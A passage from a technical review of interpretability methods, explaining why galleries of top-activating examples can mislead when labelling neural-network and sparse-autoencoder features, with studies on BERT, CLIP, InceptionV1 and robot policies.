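The top clips don't show whether the property is rarer elsewhere, although the viewer may have some information about this from other sources. If the robot were grasping something on only 5% of all steps, twenty grasps in twenty clips would be extraordinarily unlikely to occur by chance. If it were grasping something on 90% of steps, a feature that fired at random would produce such a gallery about 12% of the time. Every clip also shows a table, but that is no evidence that the feature responds to tables if the table is always in view.

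Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate a related problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on only the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit those three, and only the other images show that "animal" is too broad. They note that perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. In this example, that method gives both labels a perfect score.

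The obvious remedy is to show the viewer examples on which the feature is inactive. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests whether this helps. A language model predicts which of two images activates a feature more, across 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image encoder. In one condition it gets the feature's top images with the active patches highlighted, and in another it also gets the images with the lowest activation. Further conditions add versions of the top images reconstructed with the feature turned up or down. If a feature is nearly always at zero, though, the lowest-activation images could show almost anything. The mug team would learn more from near misses, such as an open gripper hovering over a mug or fingers closing on air.

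In the worked example, the top clips do not represent the feature's other firings, and a viewer can't discover this from a gallery of top clips alone. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this problem. If someone knows a unit's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, they can guess the midpoint for any new input and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, knowing the extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction, because another network can have the same extremes and behave very differently in between. It cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether the new value is nearer the top or the bottom.

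This is a worst-case result, and features found by training may not be as bad. The best reason to trust a top gallery is that an SAE latent stands for a single direction, so a weak firing should mean less of the same thing. Interference from overlapping directions weakens this argument. Researchers have found features whose weaker firings look nothing like the top ones, including the latent whose top contexts were lists of dates and chess moves. The team can check for this with little effort by looking at random firings. If 20 independently drawn firings were all grasps, the team could be 95% confident that precision was above 86%. The firings have to come from different episodes to avoid near-duplicates.

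**Could a correlate explain the pattern better?** A gallery can rule out some alternatives. If the clips show mugs of different colours under different lighting, neither colour nor lighting is likely to be the cause. But anything that accompanies every grasp, such as the stopped arm or the half-hidden mug, could still be the cause, and video adds many correlates of its own. Bhalla (2022) discusses the same problem with "face neurons", brain cells that respond to faces. If a cell responds less to a degraded face, it could be detecting faces or some combination of shapes that faces contain. Bhalla argues that one way to tell which is to find stimuli that are not faces but excite the cell as much or more. Herring-gull chicks peck at the red dot on a parent's bill to get food, and Tinbergen found in 1953 that they peck even harder at a stick with an exaggerated red dot, so they were evidently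 not responding to the parent as such. Similarly, a clip in which the robot's gripper closes on nothing and the feature reaches a new maximum would be strong evidence against "grasping a mug".

Nobody can exclude every correlate of a grasp, but the label is still useful for an alarm that runs on similar data, as long as the correlate always comes with a grasp. The label stops being useful once the robot moves to a kitchen where one occurs without the other.

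A gallery of clips doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. The team computes the clips from recorded inputs, and the feature's value depends only on what the network does up to the layer where the feature is measured. If the team replaced the weights in every later layer with random numbers, they would get the same twenty clips with the same traces. This is especially clear for an SAE, which reads the policy's activations from outside. Robot data contains many regularities, and some may be visible in the activations even though the policy never uses them.

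Training seems unlikely to produce such a clean signal for no purpose, which is a reason to suspect a causal role, but the signal can also be a by-product of something else the policy computes. When Huang and colleagues copied a neuron's value from one input into another, they found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role suggested by their labels. The results of causal tests also need careful interpretation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that features with large ablation effects often just help to reconstruct one dominant component of the activations, so removing one could do a lot of damage whatever its label.

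### Three assumptions that pictures encourage

Leavitt and Morcos wrote *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* because they thought the field relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They consider intuition essential for understanding, but object that a striking picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network accurately. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to "question their 'wow'".

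Of the three assumptions they warn against, the most relevant to exemplars is that a picture of a neuron's preferred input represents the neuron's behaviour. To show how it can fail, they use an example from Ferenc Huszár's 2017 blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, in which a neuron detects random noise, such as the static on an old television. An image optimised to excite this neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static the neuron normally responds to.

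This happens because, in high dimensions, the most likely point can be far from almost every sample. Suppose that each pixel varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Mid-grey is then the most likely value for every pixel, so the most likely image is grey all over. But in an image with 10,000 pixels, it is practically impossible for all of them to be near mid-grey at once. The image's distance from the all-grey image is almost always very close to 100, the square root of 10,000. Almost all images therefore lie on a thin shell around the all-grey image, and almost none lie near it. If the neuron's activation follows the likelihood of an image under this distribution, the optimiser moves towards the all-grey image.

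The example is a stronger objection to synthesised images than to real exemplars. Huszár compares the synthesised image to the peak of a distribution, and real high-activation images, roughly, to random samples from it. If a researcher ranked a million real images of static by this neuron's activation, the top twenty would lie at a distance of about 97 instead of 100. The difference would be invisible, and the gallery would correctly show static. But if the dataset contained a single blank grey image, that image would rank first, and someone who looked only at the top exemplar would be misled in the same way as someone who looked at the synthesised image.

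Leavitt and Morcos also object to the assumption that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the network's behaviour. Their best example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit selective for sentiment that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in an LSTM trained to predict text. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network's ability to detect and label sentiment hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos also cite contrary results, including a 2019 finding by Dalvi and colleagues that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

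Ablation can show whether a trained network depends on a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit, because it learned its task with the unit present. To address this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on *class selectivity*, the degree to which a neuron's responses differ between classes of input. The networks did largely as well without the selectivity, and some did better. This is good evidence against treating selective neurons as the basic parts of a network, but weaker evidence about SAE features, which are directions spread over many neurons. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to pay more attention to such distributed representations.

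The remaining assumption is that the neuron's behaviour represents the whole network's. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. Knowing all 26 letters reveals much less about what English can express than seeing how they combine into words. Likewise, a perfect account of the grasp feature would leave most of the robot's policy unexplained. The argument from the clips doesn't depend on this assumption, but readers easily make it when a paper shows one good gallery and then discusses what "the model" has learned.

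### Clips as a source of hypotheses

Exemplars can reveal features for concepts that nobody thought to test. Precision and recall require someone to choose a concept and mark where it occurs, so a team that has marked grasps, lifts and releases can only use them to find features for those. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) make this case for looking at the top images of SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Earlier methods typically tested concepts chosen in advance and needed labelled images of each one. By inspecting top images, Stevens and colleagues found features in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that respond to imagery from particular countries. One feature, which few people would have thought to test for, fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on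 Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

Viewers can name patterns that aren't on a fixed list, but only if they can recognise them. Hubel and Wiesel could identify the shadow of the slide's edge as what made the cell fire because they knew what an edge was. If a feature responded to a regularity in joint angles that no person had ever noticed, its top clips would probably look unrelated.

Visual exploration can also reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* displays common combinations of neurons rather than the top examples for one neuron, but the benefit is similar. The display helped explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". A test of accuracy on ordinary whale photographs would probably not have included a baseball.

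Exemplars are most useful for refuting a label. After finding the Brazil feature in CLIP, Stevens and colleagues looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. They found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, were of lamps, so they rejected the label "Brazil". They also found a CLIP feature that fired on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes, but the top images for its nearest counterpart in DINOv2 did not match the idea of a crash. A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a feature fires only for C, but a thousand confirming clips from the top of the ranking would not prove it. The lamps don't rule out that the DINOv2 feature fires on most Brazilian scenes, which is a question of recall.

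Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend synthesised images for exploring, not for confirming. Leavitt and Morcos describe how to move from exploring to confirming by improving a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would be little evidence that they matter. A better hypothesis is that removing such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. Their strongest version is that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on directions spread across neurons, and the result to expect if the rival is right.

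The mug team can do the same with its twenty clips. Before looking at any more data, it could predict that at least 80% of randomly chosen firings will be grasps, that the feature will fire during at least half of all grasps, and that ablating it will leave the fingers open more often than ablating an equally active feature with a different label. The team should test these predictions on new recordings, because Oikarinen and colleagues warn that testing a label on the data used to write it leads to overfitting. In the worked example, the team would find that only 45% of the firings were grasps and would have to give up the label. It should then watch the clips of the 1,100 firings without a grasp.

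## What the strongest activations leave out

The mug team's 20 clips all came from the top of the feature's activation range and from a single dataset. In a different kitchen, the same feature might activate most strongly on something else, and the new clips might look just as consistent.

### One neuron, three themes

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that the sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear label in one collection of text and an unrelated label in another. The paper lists the top sentences from several collections for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a general-purpose language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF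 pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora (collections of text). BERT receives a special marker at the start of every sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used the marker's vector in the last layer as a summary of the sentence. A "neuron" here is one of this vector's 768 coordinates. To find the top sentences for a direction $v$, they computed the dot product $\langle x, v \rangle$ with each sentence's vector $x$ and kept the ten sentences with the highest values. For a neuron, $v$ is 1 at that coordinate and 0 elsewhere, so the dot product is the neuron's activation. They did the same for random directions.

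Two annotators then examined each set of ten sentences for a shared property, which could be a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets consisted of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether it was random. The table gives the number of sets in which both annotators found a pattern.

| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
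|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions (QQP) | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (QNLI) | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be explained by annotators' tendency to see patterns in any set of sentences. The patterns in the neurons' top sentences also covered more of each set, an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences compared with 5.1 in the random sets.

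But the patterns often failed to carry over to another corpus. After merging patterns with the same meaning, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. If 80% of sets contain a pattern, four corpora should yield roughly 3.2 patterns per neuron, so an average of 2.5 distinct ones means the corpora shared few patterns. This average is rough because the table includes only five to eight neurons per corpus.

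### Why the theme changes with the corpus

This is partly because the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector alone with high accuracy. The Quora question furthest along a direction is therefore likely to be in a different region from the sentence in a novel furthest along it, even if their activations are similar. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten of one corpus's top activations were higher than any of the other's. Pooling two such corpora would not help, because the top ten sentences would all come from the same one.

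This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues call such a cluster a *local* concept. Mathematical questions, for example, might all sit in one part of the space even though no direction leads steadily from less mathematics to more. A *global* concept has a direction along which it increases steadily from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that a particular corpus occupies. A viewer who sees ten mathematical questions at the top of a neuron's list can't tell which of the three kinds of concept they reflect.

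Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the local explanation by comparing how close the top ten sentences were to each other with how close each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. They drew a histogram of each set of similarities and divided the area the two histograms share by the total area they cover. A high value means the top sentences are about as close together as nearest neighbours are. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The evidence was weaker within QNLI (p = 0.09) and the Wikipedia sample (p = 0.06). Top sentences would also resemble their neighbours if the direction stood for a global concept, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers argue that a global concept can't be responsible where the pattern changes with the corpus.

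The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction, while another recorded 1.6. Some unusual sentences also kept reappearing. A Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places. The illusion persisted when the researchers excluded these sentences.

Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for between 23% and 30% of all neuron-token pairs. Chance alone would produce 1.7%, because only two of the 120 possible orders of five numbers rise or fall steadily. For 1.9% of pairs, the count changed steadily in all four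 corpora, and in most of those cases it moved in the same direction in each. Words like "can", "is" and "was" changed most often. A person reading ten sentences would easily notice a shared topic but is unlikely to notice a few extra uses of "can".

### Neurons, random directions and SAE features

The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, as with Szegedy and colleagues' handwritten digits, so a convincing theme is hardly evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. It is uncertain how far this applies beyond BERT's last layer, because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at layers 2 and 7. They also studied vectors that summarise whole sentences rather than single words.

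SAE features may be less prone to the illusion because they are zero on most inputs. A BERT neuron takes some value on every sentence, so every corpus has ten top-activating sentences, whatever the neuron responds to. If a corpus doesn't contain what an SAE feature responds to, the feature will often stay at zero or activate only weakly, and viewers will notice this if the activation values appear next to the examples.

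In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The strongest examples for one feature were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They then gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. This feature had a higher average activation than any other feature on each sentence. The label evidently holds beyond English, but testing sentences about the bridge can't show what else the feature responds to.

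An SAE feature's apparent theme can change with the dataset. One DINOv2 feature fired on pictures of Brazil, but its top images in ImageNet were lamps. Some features also depend heavily on the data used to train the SAE. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, about 5% of the features in a large SAE never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never fired in a collection closer to the SAE's training data. A smaller SAE had fewer rarely active features in the web text, which suggests that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data.

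Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For the mug team, this would mean making separate galleries from demonstrations, from the policy's own runs and from a second kitchen, with the highest activation printed on each. If the feature reaches 9 in the first kitchen and 1.5 in the second, the second gallery shows only weak firings and should not carry the same weight. (Within a single dataset, a feature may also be confined to a few episodes.)

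### A bias that the top examples hide

A second dataset doesn't solve the problem if the team again looks only at the strongest activations. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) built a case where they already knew what a careful viewer should find. They trained a small image classifier to distinguish white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In part of the training set, they put squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. At the level of bias they examined most closely, about 60% of the pictures followed this pattern.

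The classifier used position to some extent, since its internal vectors were more alike for shapes in the same place. When O'Mahony and colleagues ranked pictures by the classifier's raw score for "square", the top six were all large squares, and their positions did not reflect this position bias. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that the classifier responded only to shape and size.

The researchers then drew six pictures at random from around the point where the score changes sign, where the classifier is unsure. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Being on the left had apparently raised the scores of other shapes to about those of squares elsewhere. Six pictures is a very small sample, but the same thing happened at other levels of bias. Accuracy on a balanced test set would not have exposed the problem either,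 because it was slightly higher at this level of bias than with no bias.

O'Mahony and colleagues then applied the idea to photographs. In a collection of celebrity portraits, blond men made up 1% of the training data, and a classifier for blond hair did badly on them. The researchers took portraits with scores near zero, removed apparent labelling errors and grouped the rest by their internal vectors. One group consisted of blond people with short hair or other features that the classifier associated with men. After they retrained the last layer on a balanced selection from such groups, accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. For pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background was a misleading clue, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.3%.

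These results favor middling scores, but they concern a classifier's outputs. A score near zero marks the boundary between two answers, so we would expect confusing cases there. An SAE feature has no such boundary halfway up its range. O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden-layer features for later work. Their experiment is therefore a reason to look at the middle of a feature's range, but it does not predict what a viewer will find there.

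The strongest activation in a gallery may also be far below the highest value a unit can reach. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adjusted input vectors step by step to raise the activation of 924 BERT neurons. The resulting vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating word in BERT's vocabulary. They conclude that words are a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. However, the optimised vectors lie in a separate part of the input space from real words, so the neurons would not receive them in ordinary use. The comparison also used single words, and a whole sentence might activate a neuron more strongly.

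### Sampling ten equal intervals

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network. Citing the BERT illusion as the reason, Gorton divided each feature's activation range, from zero to the highest activation found in ImageNet, into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from each. A viewer can then see where in the range a label stops fitting.

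Gorton's paper shows one feature from each of five layers, and all five make sense across the range of activation strengths. One responds to gradients of brightness, while the neuron most involved in representing it responds to a mixture of gradients, colour contrasts and other patterns. Gorton believes these examples are representative but does not try to show this systematically.

The ten intervals cover equal stretches of the activation scale, but they do not contain equal numbers of firings. Weak firings are usually far more common than strong ones. Suppose the mug feature's 2,000 firings are distributed like this, and the team draws two clips from each interval:

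| Activation | Intervals | Firings | Grasps | Share that are grasps | Clips drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 1 | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 2 |
| 0.9 to 2.7 | 2 | 600 | 280 | 47% | 4 |
| 2.7 to 5.4 | 3 | 400 | 365 | 91% | 6 |
| 5.4 to 9 | 4 | 200 | 195 | 98% | 8 |

About 15 of the 20 clips would show grasps. This is more informative than a gallery of 20 grasps, since the team can see that the weakest firings are something else. But a viewer who estimated precision from these clips would get 75% instead of the true 45%. The lowest interval contains 40% of the firings but supplies only 10% of the clips.

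The team could avoid this by using deciles, which split the firings into ten groups of 200, from weakest to strongest. Two clips from each decile would include about nine grasps. But deciles would devote most of the gallery to weak firings and leave only two clips for the strongest 200. Equal intervals are better for seeing how the feature changes with strength, as long as the team prints the share of firings in each interval.

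Other researchers derive the ranges from the activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a neuron's activations into clusters and look for a logical combination of concepts that fits each cluster. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) finds no reason, based on explanation quality, to ignore the clusters of lower activations. For some clusters, though, most neurons have the same labels, often colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue", so these labels are little help in understanding any one neuron.

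### Are weak activations noise?

Researchers disagree about what to do when a label fits a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones. Much of the argument concerns the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues display examples from each feature's top 20 texts, but they also tested how well the labels fit weaker activations. They chose four features that were easy to interpret: the bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each, they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the label cleanly matched the activating text, a 2 that it was only loosely related or matched something nearby, a 1 that the connection was vague or lay elsewhere in the passage, and a 0 that there was no connection. They call this measure *specificity*, a graded form of what this report calls precision.

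Strong activations got consistently high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations became weaker. Some weak activations were still related to the label. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature responded weakly to instructions about which holes mechanical parts should go through. Since the researchers picked features that were easy to interpret, the ratings probably overstate how interpretable the dictionary is as a whole.

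Templeton and colleagues consider several reasons for the decline. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond strongly to typical cases and weakly to related ones. In either case, weak activations would carry information. If the SAE instead failed to separate two features cleanly, or if overlapping directions interfere with each other, part of the weak activity would be error. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. The ratings alone don't show which of these explanations is correct.

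They are not very worried about the weakest activations, which they expect to mean little. They report that setting small activations to zero can raise specificity without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse, and that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) likewise keeps only activations above a threshold when it interprets features, and raising that threshold gives better interpretations but of fewer features.

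AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. Judging by eye from the published graph, the post estimates that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and it points out that the median activation is "irrelevant" by Anthropic's own ratings. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also warns that engineers who monitored an AI system and shut it down whenever its "code error" feature fired would get many false alarms, and that raising the threshold to avoid these would make them miss real errors. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, also notes the opposite problem, that some features activate surprisingly weakly on text that clearly fits the label.

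A commenter on AIZI's post agreed that features shouldn't be named after their maximum but thought that strength should still count, and suggested dividing the activation that falls on the labelled concept by the feature's total activation. If each firing is assigned the midpoint of its band in the table above, the mug feature's total activation is about 4,500, of which about 3,400 falls on grasps, so the label covers about 76% of the feature's activation but only 45% of its firings. The weakest 800 firings account for 8% of the total activation.

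The same reader also argued against dismissing weak activations, since later layers use them too. Suppose a later unit adds together the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. Its behaviour is easy to understand when the text praises the bridge. When both inputs are weak, its output depends on low values of the bridge feature that nobody has interpreted. Many weak activations can also add up. If 100 features at right angles to each other each have an activation of 1, their sum is a vector of length $\sqrt{100} = 10$, the same length as the contribution of a single feature with an activation of 10.

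To test whether a network uses a neuron's weaker activations, researchers can suppress one activation range at a time and measure how far the predictions shift. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest range is responsible for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different from the top-activating inputs and cannot be reliably predicted from them. A strong activation can still have more effect than a weak one, even if the many weak activations have more effect in total.

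Oikarinen and Weng's result is about neurons, which often mix several meanings. SAE features are sparser, and their weak activations may matter less. Cunningham and colleagues scored their SAE labels on only randomly chosen fragments, to measure how well a label derived from the top examples covers the feature's whole activation range. They concluded that their high scores were not due only to scoring on top examples. They think this test probably understates the advantage of SAEs over other methods, because sparse features are inactive on much of a random fragment.

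The weakest firings of an SAE feature are probably safe to ignore if zeroing them changes neither the reconstruction nor the model's output. Until a team has checked both, a label that fits only the strong firings should include the activation range it applies to, such as "grasping, above 2.7". For the mug feature, that range covers 560 of the 900 grasping steps on which the feature fires, so the narrower label is more accurate but leaves out the other 340.

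### What a maximum cannot guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues give the mathematical limit behind these problems. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that maps $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer knows which inputs give the lowest and highest activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, as well as those two values, and can use any rule to predict the activation on every other input.

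According to the theorem, no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint. For every rule and every function $f$ in the class under study, there is another function $f'$ in the same class with the same extremes, for which the prediction $\hat{f}$ fails somewhere by at least half the range:

$$\lVert f' - \hat{f} \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all possible inputs. It can't be smaller because two features that both range from 0 to 9 could have the same lowest and highest exemplars, yet on some other frame one could be at 0 and the other at 9. Any value the viewer predicts for that frame will be off by at least 4.5 for one of the two features.

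The theorem holds for unrestricted functions, for neural networks in general and for neural networks trained in the usual way, by minimising average error on a dataset. It also holds for functions made of flat pieces and for functions that only rise or only fall. For all these classes, a second theorem gives the same negative result for the easier question of whether a new activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, unless the function is constant.

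Stronger assumptions help less than one might expect. If the limit on a function's rate of change is low enough, the viewer can answer the easier question but still can't predict the exact value. A linear function of one input is determined by its values at the two ends of its range, but a linear function of two inputs isn't determined by its minimum and maximum. Take $f(x, y) = ax + (1-a)y$, with $x$, $y$ and $a$ all between 0 and 1. Its minimum is always 0, at (0, 0), and its maximum is always 1, at (1, 1), but its value at (1, 0) is $a$, which could be almost anything in between. This matters for SAEs because, before negative values are set to zero, a latent is a linear function (plus a constant) of an activation vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

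For an ordinary trained network, the theorem shows only that a unit's extremes can't rule out erratic behavior between them, not that the unit behaves that way. It also measures the error at the single worst input, which might never occur in practice, so a label could still be right for nearly every frame the robot sees. And the viewer in the theorem knows only two inputs. Every clip from the middle of the range adds information, although no finite number of clips can settle how a function behaves between its extremes if nothing else is known about it.

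Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised an image to maximise each class score and compared the activations it caused with those caused by natural photographs. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthesised image differed from those for photographs of the same class about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third. Real examples avoid this problem with synthesised images, but they still come only from the top of the feature's activation range.

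Exemplars can also mislead by design. Geirhos and colleagues modified networks so that the synthesised images showed unrelated content while the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. They therefore advise auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on synthesised images when checking a network that someone else trained. They also cite later work in which researchers manipulated natural examples.

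## General features and features tied to a few episodes

If all of the mug team's top clips show a grasp, the feature may respond to grasping in any scene. It may instead respond to one recorded scene, such as a kitchen with a red tablecloth, and the clips may show grasps only because the robot grasps a mug in every episode from that kitchen. Swann and colleagues used replays from robot policies to tell these cases apart. They call a feature *general* if it represents something that recurs across episodes, tasks and scenes, and *memorised* if it is tuned to a specific episode, scene or narrow version of a task. By their count, almost all the features they found were memorised, including most of those whose clips were easy to interpret.

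### Labelling features by hand

The main policy Swann and colleagues studied, π0.5, combines PaliGemma, a model that processes images and text, with a smaller network, the action expert, that generates movements. Its developers had fine-tuned one version on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and another on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. Swann and colleagues recorded activations on 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks, and on 2,000 DROID episodes with 1,545 different instructions, deliberately including 250 failures among the latter. For each layer, they fitted an SAE to one averaged vector per time step. The PaliGemma SAEs had as many features as the vectors had dimensions, 2,048, because larger dictionaries contained many more dead features.

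Labelling starts with a randomly selected episode in the *activation viewer*, a heatmap with a row for each of the 50 to 100 most active features in a layer, lined up with the camera frames. Short, strong bursts that coincide with grasps, placements or the appearance of an object suggest a general feature, while near-constant activity unrelated to these events suggests a memorised one.

The labeller then looks up the feature in a search index, which returns the steps in the dataset where it activates most strongly and the top ten episodes, ranked by peak activation. A general feature should peak at the same kind of event in many episodes and tasks. A memorised feature peaks in only one or a few episodes, and its activation drops steeply after the top episode. The labeller also opens the ten episodes in the viewer to check that they show the same pattern over time as the first.

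Swann and colleagues called a feature general only if it fired in bursts at consistent events across its top episodes, showed the same pattern in held-out episodes, and was active across a large part of the data according to dataset-wide statistics. They called a feature memorised only if it stayed active throughout its top episodes, those episodes came from at most two scenes, and the statistics showed that it fired on only a small part of the data. They left out any feature whose search results were ambiguous.

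### Four measures and a classifier

Each feature has four statistics. Let $s_t^{(e)}$ be 1 if the feature is active at step $t$ of episode $e$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_t^{(e)}$ be its activation at that step. The dataset has $N$ episodes, episode $e$ has $T_e$ steps, and $A$ is the set of episodes in which the feature is active at least once. An *onset* is a switch from inactive to active, and $o_e$ is the number of onsets in episode $e$.

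*Episode coverage* is the share of episodes in which the feature fires:

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}$$

The *mean onset count* is the average number of separate bursts in those episodes:

$$\bar{o} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{e \in A} o_e$$

The *mean activation magnitude* is the average strength over active steps:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_e \sum_t s_t^{(e)} a_t^{(e)}}{\sum_e \sum_t s_t^{(e)}}$$

The *relative run length* is the length of a typical burst as a share of the episode:

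$$\bar{\ell}_r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{e \in A} \frac{1}{T_e}\cdot\frac{\sum_t s_t^{(e)}}{o_e}$$

Suppose a feature in the mug robot fires in 300 of the 400 episodes, twice in each, for 10 of the 150 steps each time. Its coverage is 0.75, its onset count is 2 and its relative run length is 0.07. A feature that fires only in the eight episodes with the red tablecloth, and stays on throughout them, has a coverage of 0.02, an onset count of 1 and a relative run length of 1.

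To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 30 hand-labelled ones from a single layer, 15 general and 15 memorised. It multiplies each measure by a fitted weight and adds the results to a constant. The total, $z$, gives the probability that the feature is general:

$$P(\text{general}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each dataset got its own classifier, with its own constant and weights.

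| | Constant | Onset count | Coverage | Magnitude | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 |

If we ignore magnitude, the LIBERO classifier would give the mug robot's bursty feature a probability of about 0.71 and the tablecloth feature about 0.07. Swann and colleagues tested the classifiers by leaving out one labelled feature at a time and predicting its label from the rest. The LIBERO classifier was right on all 30 and the DROID classifier on 29.

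### Easy to interpret but memorised

Before classifying the features, Swann and colleagues estimated how many a person could interpret. They drew 20 at random from each of six dictionaries, two for each version of π0.5 and two for OpenVLA, a policy that uses one language model for both perception and action. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently coincided with an identifiable event or visual state, within and across episodes. By this standard, 95 of the 120 features (79%) were interpretable. The classifier found very few general features.

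| Policy and recordings | Layers | Features | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 1.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 0, 5, 11, 17 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 5.1% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 0, 5, 11, 17 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
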